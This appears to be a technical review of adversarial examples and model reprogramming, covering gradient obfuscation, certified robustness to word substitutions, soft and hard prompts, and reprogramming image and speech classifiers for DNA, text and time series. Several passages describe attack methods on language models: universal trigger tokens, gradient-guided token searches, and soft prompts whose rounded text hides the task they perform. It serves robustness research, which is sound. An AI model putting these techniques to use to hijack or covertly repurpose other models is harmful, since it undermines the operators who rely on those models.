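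*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect ungrammatical phrases like "zoning tapping fiennes", and aims for natural-sounding ones instead. Requiring phrases to sound natural leaves fewer to choose from, as stricter limits on synonyms do.

A trigger is a few fixed tokens placed next to an unchanged text, a form that the reprogramming tests on text classifiers did not include. One to three tokens evidently give an attacker a lot of control over the output. But like a universal perturbation for images, a trigger only has to force one answer, which is less than reprogramming requires.

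### Thermometer encoding and hidden gradients

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether discrete input makes image classifiers safer. In *Thermometer Encoding*, they replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10 and 0 otherwise, counting from k = 0. A brightness of 0.33 becomes 1111000000, and raising it to 0.41 switches on one more bit. Neighbouring brightness levels keep similar codes, but the network's input now changes in jumps.

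The jumps were supposed to break the nearly linear response that the fast gradient sign method exploits. They also block the ordinary gradient, because a slight change in brightness usually changes no bits and the slope is then zero.

Buckman and colleagues reported that their encoding, combined with adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack they knew of from 50.00 to 79.16 percent. They attacked their own networks using a relaxation that searches over mixtures of brightness levels, then converts the result to a valid code.

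The encoding had removed very few of the attacker's options. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* describes networks with 16 levels, whose boundaries are 0.0625 apart, and an attacker who can move a CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 0.031 in either direction. Almost every pixel value between the first and last boundaries is close enough to one of them for the attacker to switch a bit. The attacker only needed to know which way to move each pixel.

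Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this out with an approximate gradient. They computed the network's output from the real code, but on the way back they replaced each jump with a ramp,

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

where x is the pixel value and l the number of levels. The ramp has a slope wherever the bit is on, so information about the loss can reach the pixel again. The resulting gradient is wrong in detail, but over many steps it points in a useful direction.

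Without adversarial training, the network with thermometer encoding kept 50 percent accuracy under the relaxed attack but 0 percent under the attack using the approximate gradient, with the same limit on pixel changes. With adversarial training, the approximate gradient reduced its accuracy from 80 to 30 percent, whereas an adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47 percent. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training. Discrete input made the final system less robust because it led the people training the network to overestimate the strength of their attack.

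Adversarial images made for a different network had already reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67 percent, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80 percent. An attacker with full access can do anything an attacker without it can, so the designers' attack must have been weaker than it could have been. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another way to get around the encoding, which takes gradients from substitute networks instead.

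A defence can therefore hide the gradient without removing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference depended on hidden or unusable gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The case is also relevant to relaxations for text. Using the smooth ramp on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective than keeping the real code on the forward pass, presumably because an input that fools a network as a mixture may not fool it as a valid code.

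Coarser input can still remove some adversarial examples. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, report that cutting the number of pixel levels from 256 to 4 greatly improves robustness. If the boundaries between levels are evenly spaced, a change of 0.031 can move a pixel across a boundary only if the pixel starts within that distance of one, which is true for about 19 percent of the brightness range. Rounding removes all other changes, but the pixels that cross jump by a quarter of the range or more. Athalye and colleagues also defeated a defence that reduces the number of levels. They computed the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged. A robustness figure for coarse pixels therefore means little unless the attack takes the rounding into account.

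### Checking every substitution

Discrete input helps a defender because the set of allowed changes is finite and sometimes small enough to check completely. For example, suppose a sentence has 20 words, each word has 10 substitutes, and at most three words may change. There are 20 × 10 = 200 variants with one change, 190 × 100 = 19,000 with two, and 1,140 × 1,000 = 1,140,000 with three, for a total of 1,159,200. At a thousand sentences per second, a computer can test them all in about 19 minutes. If none changes the label, the sentence has no adversarial example within these limits, regardless of the network's gradients.

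If every word may change, each position has 11 options and the total is 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰. The same computer would need 21 billion years to check them all. Film reviews are longer, and those that Jia and colleagues studied had a median of 10³¹ variants. A finite set of variants can still be too large to check. Stored images also have finitely many variants, but if each value in an Inception V3 input may move by a single level, the number of variants has about 128,000 digits.

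Jia and colleagues avoid listing the variants by using interval bound propagation, a method first developed for images. For each word, they take the embeddings of all its allowed substitutes and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every possible embedding at that position. They then calculate lower and upper bounds for each unit in the next layer, and continue to the output. The amount of computation grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the label.

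However, the box also contains points that belong to no word. Suppose three interchangeable words have the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the network gives the correct label when 2z₁ − z₂ + 1.5 is positive. The words score 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5, so the network labels all three correctly. But the box spans 0 to 2 in both coordinates, and its corner (0, 2) scores −0.5, so the method can't certify this network, although no attack exists. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter region, a simplex, which for a single word contains only weighted mixtures of the allowed symbols.

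Training can bring the bounds closer to the true values. Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimise the worst-case loss, adjusting the embeddings during training so that the boxes fitted better. They also attacked the networks with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines altered texts and needs no gradient. The table gives accuracies in percent for a CNN on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Under attack | Certified |
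|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With worst-case bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The attack may miss adversarial examples and the certificate may reject safe reviews, so the true accuracy under the worst substitutions lies between the two columns. That range is less than one percentage point for the last network but 35 points for the network trained on altered copies, where the certificate gives almost no information. Calculating the certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. However, the robust network was less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 81 percent instead of 89.

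A certificate also covers only the substitutions on the list, not inserted phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes", deleted words or rewritten sentences. If the list contains bad synonyms, a certified network has to give the same answer to texts with different meanings.

Deeper networks need other methods because, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use for BERT. The paper's method certifies 76.45 percent of IMDB film reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) continues the research on certificates against word substitutions.

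### Measurements from 2026

HotFlip and the first triggers and certificates for text date from 2017 to 2019 and were mostly applied to small recurrent networks and CNNs. Attacks on newer models still rely on similar searches. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) focuses on replacing words, and *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that rank words by importance before replacing them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that attacks on classifiers, search rankings and the safeguards of chat models share much of their structure.

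*WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector that reads the requests sent to a website to find web attacks. The detector's accuracy was between 63.23 and 83.92 percent under four black-box attacks and one white-box attack, all of which replaced parts of the requests. The white-box attack, which uses gradients to rank the words, had the highest success rate on both datasets, so gradients still help an attacker choose where to change discrete input.

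These accuracies are far above the ordinary CNN's 7.9 percent on film reviews, but the data, the allowed changes and the searches all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more robust. The accuracies are also only upper limits on robustness, since a better search might find more errors. However, some of the errors may not matter in practice, because the similarity scores in *WADBERT* don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful, and it isn't dangerous for a detector to miss an attack that no longer works.

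## What changes when a language model is given vectors instead of tokens

Language models allow a closer comparison of continuous and discrete input, because one frozen network can take both. A soft prompt consists of learned vectors placed among the embeddings of a text, and a hard prompt consists of real tokens added to the text. Both leave the target text unchanged, as a frame around an image leaves the picture unchanged. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of prompt need different search methods, but the network, task and examples can stay the same.

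### Learned vectors at both ends

In *WARP*, Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May explicitly presented soft prompts as reprogramming. Their main source network was RoBERTa-large, a transformer with 355 million weights trained to fill in missing words. They placed up to 20 learned vectors before, between and after the target task's sentences, and added a blank for the network to fill. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, the same as an ordinary token's embedding.

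At the blank, RoBERTa computes an output vector f(x), which it would normally compare with every word in its vocabulary. WARP instead compares it with one learned vector v_c for each class c:

p(c | x) = exp(v_c·f(x)) / Σ_k exp(v_k·f(x)).

Gradient training adjusts the prompt vectors and the class vectors together. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so a task with 20 prompt vectors and three classes has 23 × 1,024 = 23,552 learned numbers. The prompt vectors are the program, and the class vectors are a learned linear label map.

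Varying the number of prompt vectors helps separate the contributions of the two. The table gives validation scores. In MNLI, the network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 consists of positive and negative film reviews. The average covers eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests.

| What is trained | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
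| Class vectors only | 70.9 | 89.8 | 72.4 |
| Class vectors and 1 prompt vector | 83.9 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| Class vectors and 8 prompt vectors | 87.6 | 95.4 | 82.1 |
| Class vectors and 20 prompt vectors | 88.2 | 96.0 | 84.8 |
| All the network's weights | 90.2 | 96.4 | 88.9 |

A single prompt vector adds 13 points on MNLI, so the program clearly matters there. On SST-2, the label map alone accounts for most of the score, much as it did with image networks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so these scores don't separate the effect of learned features from that of the architecture.

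The benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest. WARP scored 81.6 on the GLUE test server, the highest score among submissions that trained fewer than 25 million parameters. A submission using adapters, which are small trained modules inserted between the layers, scored 80.2, but it was built on BERT, an older network. When both methods used RoBERTa, adapters averaged 88.3 on the validation data and the best version of WARP averaged 86.4.

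When only 32 training examples were available, WARP used a different network, ALBERT, and took a vote among 20 trained programs that started from human-written prompts. On one test of textual implication, it got 82.4 percent right, against 75.6 percent for GPT-3, a far larger model that only read the examples as part of its input. On another, WARP got 69.1 percent and GPT-3 got 69.0, a negligible difference.

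### The same network with real tokens

AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) searches for a prompt made of real tokens and shortlists candidates with a gradient estimate like HotFlip's. With RoBERTa-large and three or six tokens, it reached 91.2 percent on SST-2, compared with 93.8 percent for WARP with one prompt vector. Some of this gap may come from the label map, because AutoPrompt adds no learned numbers to the model, whereas WARP learns class vectors that reach 89.8 percent without any prompt vectors. It would be fairer to compare WARP with a prompt of real tokens that also uses learned class vectors.

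The gap also depends on the amount of data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared AutoPrompt and WARP with ten prompt positions each. They found no significant difference with a few hundred training examples or fewer, and WARP did better only with more. The extra freedom of vectors seems to help only when there are enough examples to use it. On two small textual entailment datasets, however, WARP succeeded while AutoPrompt got no meaningful results.

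Later searches for hard prompts have used reinforcement learning or local edits without gradients, but none can efficiently guarantee finding the best prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any token prompt of limited length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Their proof builds a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so it concerns the worst case and doesn't show how hard the search is on RoBERTa. Searching for vectors by gradient descent doesn't guarantee finding the best ones either.

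### What rounding loses

Training vectors with gradients and then rounding each one to a token can go badly wrong, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They rounded each vector to the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it, and looked for soft prompts that did one task but rounded to text about something else.

To find these prompts, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss, equal to 0.01 times the average squared distance between the prompt vectors and the embeddings of a chosen text. They tested GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks with 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the penalty lowered average accuracy only from 92.4 to 91.9 percent, and the rounded prompts shared 98 percent of their words with the chosen texts. The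 worst results were on a question task, where accuracy fell from 88.0 to 86.0 percent and the overlap was 86 percent.

One soft prompt rounded exactly to a line of code that keeps a number within a range. It sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5 percent accuracy, about as well as soft prompts trained without the penalty. All five tasks used the same target texts, so a reader can't tell from the rounded text which task a prompt performs. Soft prompts that rounded to a correct description of their task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text.

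Rounding vectors to tokens can remove a program. For example, suppose two tokens have the embeddings a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and a unit in the network computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1.2). The unit outputs zero for either token and for any weighted mixture of them, because the coordinates of a mixture add up to 1. The vector (0.9, 0.6) gives an output of 0.3. This vector rounds to a, because its dot product is 0.9 with a and only 0.6 with b, and after rounding the unit outputs zero.

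Rounding doesn't always remove every trace of the task. Some of the published examples differ from the chosen text by one word: "terrible" for film reviews, and "Category" or "Messi" for news topics, which include sport. These few examples suggest that useful words can remain when the penalty doesn't eliminate them.

The effect was stronger in longer prompts and larger networks. With four tokens, Khashabi and colleagues could not both match the chosen text closely and maintain accuracy, but with 14 or more they could. The loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent for the largest. The researchers point out that a search over mixtures of words, as in relaxation, has the same difficulty.

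### How much a token or a vector can select

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so six tokens carry at most 94 bits. One RoBERTa vector stored with 16 bits per number takes up 16,384 bits. That is only an upper limit on its capacity, because the network may respond the same way to many vectors.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, measured part of this capacity in LLaMA-7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Starting the model with each token gave 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. One-token prompts could produce at most 32,000, so the demonstrated advantage over that limit is only about half a bit.

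In theory the difference can be much larger. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 tasks that assign an answer token to each possible input token. A one-token prompt can select at most three of them, but Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single vector can select any of the 27. For the task that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1, the vector is (2/3, 3/3, 1/3), and the network looks up the entry for the input token.

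This program is a table of answers, and the network only looks them up. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that trained transformers don't work like this, and that someone who already had the table would not need a learning algorithm.

### What a prefix cannot change

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), work parallel to WARP, introduced learned vectors at every layer of a frozen language model. Such a prefix can do anything a soft prompt can, and a soft prompt can do anything a hard prompt can. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to soft and hard prompts.

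The main limit concerns attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different positions. For each position, the network calculates a score s_j for every position j that it can draw on, and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_r exp(s_r).

The output t is the sum of the positions' value vectors, multiplied by these weights. A prefix vector with score s₀ adds exp(s₀) to the denominator and leaves the other numerators alone. The new weights and output are

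a′_j = (1 − a′₀)a_j and t′ = a′₀u + (1 − a′₀)t,

where u is the prefix's value vector.

For example, suppose two words have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a prefix takes half the attention. Their weights become 0.375 and 0.125, still in the ratio of three to one. Within that layer, no prefix can give the second word more weight than the first. The prefix can only pull the output towards u. The size of the pull depends on the text, so a prefix does more than a program in a linear model, which only causes a constant shift.

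Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a single-layer network to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 percent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy, while using a prefix of one vector gave 0 percent. They then trained another single-layer network to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one to each digit, or add two to each digit. The four tasks came up equally often, with no indication of which was wanted. A suitable prefix could make the network perform any of them with 90 to 98 percent accuracy.

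A prefix of ten vectors could also combine skills. With such a prefix, a 40-layer network sorted digits and then added one to each with 93 percent accuracy, although it had not been trained on that combination. Accuracy was 1 percent on the new task of counting how often each digit occurred. In a similar four-layer network, a small change to the weights achieved 92 percent accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of learned values achieved 0 percent.

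These results support the learned-features view, since the prefixes worked when the network already had the necessary skills. The failure to sort in descending order follows closely from the limit on attention. The failure to count is weaker evidence. A prefix in one layer changes the input to the next layer and can change that layer's attention, so the search may have missed a prefix that works.

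*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Since prefix-tuning still performed badly, the paper disputes that fixed attention is the reason. These measurements don't contradict the theorem, which holds for a single layer with unchanged input, but they make it a poor explanation for the performance of a deep network.

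### How a prefix can still be universal

Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers grows linearly with the sequence's length.

A newer proof by Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, shows how this can work even with random weights. Their prompt stores n points x_i with their target values y_i. For a new input x, the network approximately returns

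Σ_i k_i y_i / Σ_i k_i, with k_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2h²)),

which is an average that gives nearby points more weight. The width h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. For f(x) = x², suppose the stored points are 0, 1 and 2 and h = 0.5. At x = 1, the weights are 0.135, 1 and 0.135, and the result is 1.21 instead of 1. More points and a smaller h bring it closer.

Attention can produce these weights because

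−‖x − x_i‖²/(2h²) = x·x_i/h² − ‖x_i‖²/(2h²) − ‖x‖²/(2h²).

The last term is the same for every stored point, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The rest is a linear function of x plus a constant. An attention score for a fixed prompt vector has the same form, so Hsu and Lai can find each vector by solving linear equations. They solve for the stored value y_i in the same way, and raise all the prompt's scores so that x's attention to itself becomes negligible. If the model's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a solution exists with probability 1.

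The number of prompt vectors, n, needed for a given error bound rises steeply with d, the number of dimensions in which the input varies. For functions with a limited slope, the bound falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many prompt vectors when d is 1 and 64 times as many when d is 10.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because, as *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) explains, they concern different uses of attention. The limit applies to how words in the text attend to one another, while in this construction the input attends to the prompt. The theorems also make different assumptions about the weights. Hsu and Lai point out that earlier universality proofs rely on particular weights that training may never produce. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses an eight-layer transformer with a special activation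 function in its first layer.

Hsu and Lai do not need special weights, but their network has only one layer and takes a list of real numbers as input. Their theorem supports the view that architecture is enough, in the limited sense that random attention can interpolate between stored answers. By construction, anyone with the same stored points could compute the weighted average directly and get much the same result.

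The limits remain when the weights are fixed and the input is text-like. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes two examples that share a token. A soft prompt can't make a single-layer transformer reproduce both, even if the prompt is made longer.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that soft prompts can't "reprogram" a pretrained model to arbitrary targets. In one case, the model had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases, and the target was a mixture of just two coins. Soft prompts improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. If the two coins land heads 20 and 80 percent of the time, the ideal predictor has to move quickly towards one coin's bias and also hold steady. A hard prompt can be thought of as a record of earlier flips. A short record lets the prediction move quickly, but it takes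 a long one to hold it steady.

### What tokens can do in principle

A universality theorem also exists for tokens. *Ask, and it shall be given*, presented at ICLR in 2025, proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Limited precision per token doesn't prevent this, because a longer prompt can hold a longer program.

Yu and colleagues prove that hard prompts are incomplete: for some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind they define can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with low loss if the prompt's length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers. They attribute the difference from the earlier theorem to that theorem's use of a specially constructed transformer. But their result covers every transformer within their definition, so the two papers must also differ in what they count as a transformer or as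 a correct answer.

Part of the difficulty is that a long prompt draws attention away from the question. If all attention scores are equal, a ten-token question after a 990-token prompt gets 1 percent of the attention. Yu and colleagues show that if the prompt is long enough, questions with the same length and the same last token lead to nearly the same output. But the influence of a very short prompt fades over a long answer.

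These limits hardly restrict reprogramming for classification, where the answer can be a single token. The incompleteness proof allows answers of any length, but Yu and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable hard prompt, a transformer designed around a known set of questions can give any answers of bounded length.

### Who can supply vectors

Most public services accept only text. Petrov and colleagues write that users of commercial models usually send requests in natural language and receive responses. Users can't give such a service a soft prompt, and WARP's class vectors would also require the network's internal output. Petrov and colleagues note that some researchers have called for services to accept prefixes.

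Anyone who runs an open model can supply vectors, but they can also change the weights, which worked much better in the counting experiment. People who can't change the weights have the most reason to want soft prompts, but they usually can't supply vectors either.

Even a hard prompt found on a local copy may turn into different tokens when sent to a service, because the service splits the text into tokens itself. For example, a search could choose the token "th" followed by "e", which the service would read as the single token "the".

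## Whether a program can cross from one type of input to another

Reprogramming can cross between types of input in two directions. Symbols, such as words or DNA bases, can go into a network built for continuous input, or a continuous signal, such as a heart trace, can go into a network built for symbols. Several image classifiers have worked well on symbols. Work in the other direction has mostly given language models vectors instead of tokens.

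### Drawing a sequence as a picture

*Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) made ImageNet classifiers label texts and DNA sequences. The program is a table with one small square image patch for every token in the target vocabulary. The input map looks up the patch for each token, limits its values with tanh, and places the patches side by side in rows. A padding token fills any leftover squares.

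The whole image measures 384 by 384 pixels, so it can hold 24 × 24 = 576 tokens when each patch is 16 by 16 pixels. Larger patches worked better for short sequences in early trials, so Neekhara and colleagues used patches of 48 by 48 pixels for DNA sequences of 60 bases. At that size, the image can hold 64 tokens.

Each patch depends on only one token, whereas the earlier table for text classifiers needed a window of several neighbouring tokens and did much worse without it. A patch can vary far more than a replacement word, since a 48-by-48 patch in three colours has 6,912 adjustable values, while a word from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one choice among 10,000. The DNA programs are still small, with 27,648 values for the four bases at this patch size and 3,072 at 16 by 16, not counting the padding.

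The search is also easier than it was for text classifiers. The target token only selects a patch, and the patch's values are continuous, so the gradient passes from the loss through the pixels to the table without any relaxation. Neekhara and colleagues had white-box access and trained each program for up to 100,000 steps, with four sequences per step.

### Two ways to read the labels

When the target task had fewer classes than ImageNet, Neekhara and colleagues assigned ten ImageNet labels to each target class. They submitted a blank image, ranked the labels by score, and distributed them to the classes in turn. The score for a class was the highest score among its ten labels. Earlier work had used the average, but the maximum made training faster.

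The maximum should also let the attacker use a service that returns only its top label, because that label belongs to the class with the highest score. This works only if the top label is assigned to a class. With two classes, 980 of the 1,000 labels are assigned to neither. The training loss compares only the other 20, so it doesn't prevent an unassigned label from ranking first.

For target tasks with more classes than the source task, they used a learned linear label map,

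Z′ = θ′ · softmax(Z),

where Z contains the source network's scores for q labels and θ′ has one row of learned weights for each target class. To test it, they gave the attacker access to only a few ImageNet labels. One task was to sort encyclopedia articles from DBPedia, a database built from Wikipedia, into 14 categories. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Labels available | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 | EfficientNet-B4 |
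|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.34 | 83.16 | 84.17 | 92.95 |
| 10 | 98.01 | 96.84 | 94.88 | 97.16 |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. The other three networks are CNNs.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two free values, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The label map divides the triangle into 14 regions, and the program and the network have to put each article in the right one. The label map has only 14 × 3 = 42 weights, so it can't be doing most of the classification. This method needs the actual probabilities, because an attacker who saw only the most probable of the three labels could give at most three different answers.

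### Results on DNA

The two DNA tasks gave the strongest results. The first was to find splice sites, the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that remain in its final message) and introns (the parts the cell cuts out). A sequence can contain an exon-to-intron boundary, an intron-to-exon boundary, or neither. The second was to tell whether a stretch of 500 bases wraps around a histone, a protein that packs DNA. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

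| Method | Splice sites | Histones |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogrammed vision transformer | 95.31 | 82.57 |
| Reprogrammed Inception V3 | 95.10 | 80.29 |
| Reprogrammed ResNet-50 | 94.48 | 78.16 |
| Reprogrammed EfficientNet-B4 | 92.04 | 80.16 |
| Inception V3 with random weights | 91.22 | 64.20 |
| ResNet-50 with random weights | 48.57 | 73.00 |
| EfficientNet-B4 with random weights | 50.20 | 51.17 |
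| Bi-LSTM trained from scratch | 93.26 | 86.84 |
| One-dimensional CNN trained from scratch | 83.87 | 85.43 |
| Counts of short subsequences | 72.24 | 78.89 |
| Counts of single bases | 51.42 | 75.68 |
| Program without a network | 50.41 | 75.12 |

On splice sites, the vision transformer classified 467 of the 490 test sequences correctly and the Bi-LSTM 457, a difference that could be chance. On histones, with 1,497 test sequences, the Bi-LSTM is clearly better. Still, a network trained to classify photographs came close to networks trained directly on DNA.

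Neekhara and colleagues conclude that training the source network is essential for tasks that depend on the structure of a sequence. The untrained Inception V3's result on splice sites is hard to reconcile with that. Its accuracy was 91.22 percent, which is only 19 fewer correct sequences than the trained version and more than seven points above the one-dimensional CNN trained from scratch. The other two untrained CNNs did no better than always answering "neither", which is correct for about half the sequences in this dataset. Their normalisation settings may be the cause, because Englert and Lazić found that untrained networks need suitable ones. On histones, training clearly helped all three CNNs, and Neekhara and colleagues report that it also helped the vision transformer on both DNA tasks.

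Testing the program without a network was meant to show how much the network contributes. The supplement to the published version, *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), describes a classifier that averages the patches of all the tokens in a sequence and applies a linear layer. Averaging discards the order of the bases, so this classifier can use only their counts. Its scores are close to those for counts of single bases.

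The mosaic, however, keeps every base in a fixed place, and position matters a great deal in the splice dataset. The possible boundary is always in the middle of the sequence, and introns nearly always begin with the bases GT and end with AG. A classifier that scores each base at each position separately should therefore do well without detecting longer patterns. The network may be doing little more than recording where each base was.

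Even a linear network with fixed random weights could supply that. Let w_{c,k} be its weights for class c on the pixels of the k-th square, and let θ_b be the patch for base b. That base then adds

w_{c,k}·θ_b

to the score for class c. With three classes and 60 positions, choosing all these contributions freely means solving 180 equations for each base, and each patch has 6,912 unknowns. Random weights make the equations independent, so a solution exists. The tanh only limits its scale, which doesn't affect which class scores highest.

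A smaller example has two positions and patches of two values. The weights are (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second. If the patch for A is (1, −1) and all other patches are (0, 0), the network adds 1 for an A at the first position and subtracts 1 for an A at the second. If patches had only one value and the weight were the same at both positions, an A would add the same amount at either position.

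This is consistent with the rule that no program can reprogram a linear network, because that rule applies to a program added to an unchanged input. Here the program determines the code that replaces each symbol, so it controls the input much more than an image frame does. A high score on splice sites is therefore weaker evidence of learned features.

### Results on text

On text, the program often did better without the network. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of three trained CNNs, the program alone, and a linear classifier based on how often words or short phrases occur.

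| Task | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 | EfficientNet-B4 | Program alone | Word counts | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 93.29 | 89.19 | 93.47 | 89.86 | 92.93 | 95.94 |
| Film reviews | 85.60 | 80.67 | 87.26 | 87.75 | 88.52 | 89.43 |
| News topics | 89.88 | 89.78 | 90.46 | 91.39 | 90.92 | 91.45 |
| DBPedia articles | 96.31 | 95.70 | 96.77 | 97.01 | 97.16 | 97.78 |

On three of the four tasks, the program alone scores higher than it does with any of the three CNNs. The patches encode which words are positive or which belong to sport, and a linear layer can add up that information at least as well as a photograph classifier can. On the fourth task, Yelp reviews, two of the CNNs raise the score by more than three points, but only to about the level of a classifier that uses word counts.

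Training mattered little for the vision transformer on text. Neekhara and colleagues got competitive results from it with random weights, including the highest accuracy of any reprogrammed network on film reviews. They attribute this to the tasks, which need only keywords. The untrained CNNs mostly did badly. EfficientNet-B4 scored 24.87 percent when classifying news into four topics, where guessing gives 25 percent. Since the program alone reached 91.39 percent on the same task, the network was losing information that the patches already contained.

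### Hidden programs and running time

Neekhara and colleagues also hid the mosaic in a photograph, much as Elsayed and colleagues hid digits, again using the same photograph for every input. They let each pixel value change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels out of 255, and trained for twice as many steps.

Hiding lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on splice sites from 95.31 to 95.10 percent, a difference of one test sequence. On histones, its accuracy fell from 82.57 to 76.62 percent, hardly better than counting bases. Accuracy may have fallen less on splice sites because each base covers nine times the area it does in the histone task, where 16-by-16 patches fill most of the image. On DBPedia articles, Inception V3 dropped from 95.70 to 81.46 percent and EfficientNet-B4 from 96.77 to 79.53 percent.

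The program runs quickly because it only looks up patches and arranges them. The supplement reports these average times, in milliseconds, for a sequence of 500 tokens.

| System | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 161.5 | 13.9 |
| One-dimensional CNN | 383.2 | 2.2 |

The times for the program don't include running the image classifier. That makes sense for an attacker who uses someone else's service to run the classifier. Anyone running both parts also has to run a vision transformer with 86.9 million weights, so these figures don't show that classifying text by reprogramming takes less computation overall.

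### Molecules and proteins

Researchers have also reprogrammed networks for biological sequences other than DNA. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) cites 2020 work by Vinod and colleagues that reprogrammed text models for molecule-learning tasks in biochemistry. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning* avoids the search for replacement words by linking the two vocabularies through their embeddings. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and each kind can have its own vector in the language model's embedding space. In a model with 768 numbers per embedding, such as BERT-base, 20 vectors hold at most 15,360 values, however the program calculates them. The earlier table of real tokens would need 600,000 values for a vocabulary of 30,000, even with no window of neighbours. The source network was trained on discrete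 text but receives continuous vectors here, so the program has the same freedom as one that draws patches.

### Time series in a speech model

When both types of input are continuous, reprogramming a network from one to the other needs hardly any new method. Yang and colleagues reprogrammed speech classifiers to classify time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart traces. The speech classifiers had learned to recognise 35 spoken words from 105,829 recordings. At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second recording is a list of 16,000 numbers, and a time series is a shorter list of the same kind.

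The input map works like the image frame, but in one dimension, with the series in place of the picture. A series of 500 measurements leaves 15,500 places for the program. Yang and colleagues tried more complicated input maps but found little gain. Each target class gets a random group of spoken words, and its score is the average of those words' probabilities. For example, "yes" and "no" might stand for a normal heartbeat, and "up" and "down" for a shortage of blood to the heart.

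The results were competitive with the best earlier methods on 19 of 30 standard datasets. Speech networks trained on short commands worked better than the same designs trained on other sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because the commands are about as short as many of the series. These networks are small, with roughly 200,000 weights, so one frame can have up to a twelfth as many learned values as the network.

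Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + 2√K · W₁.

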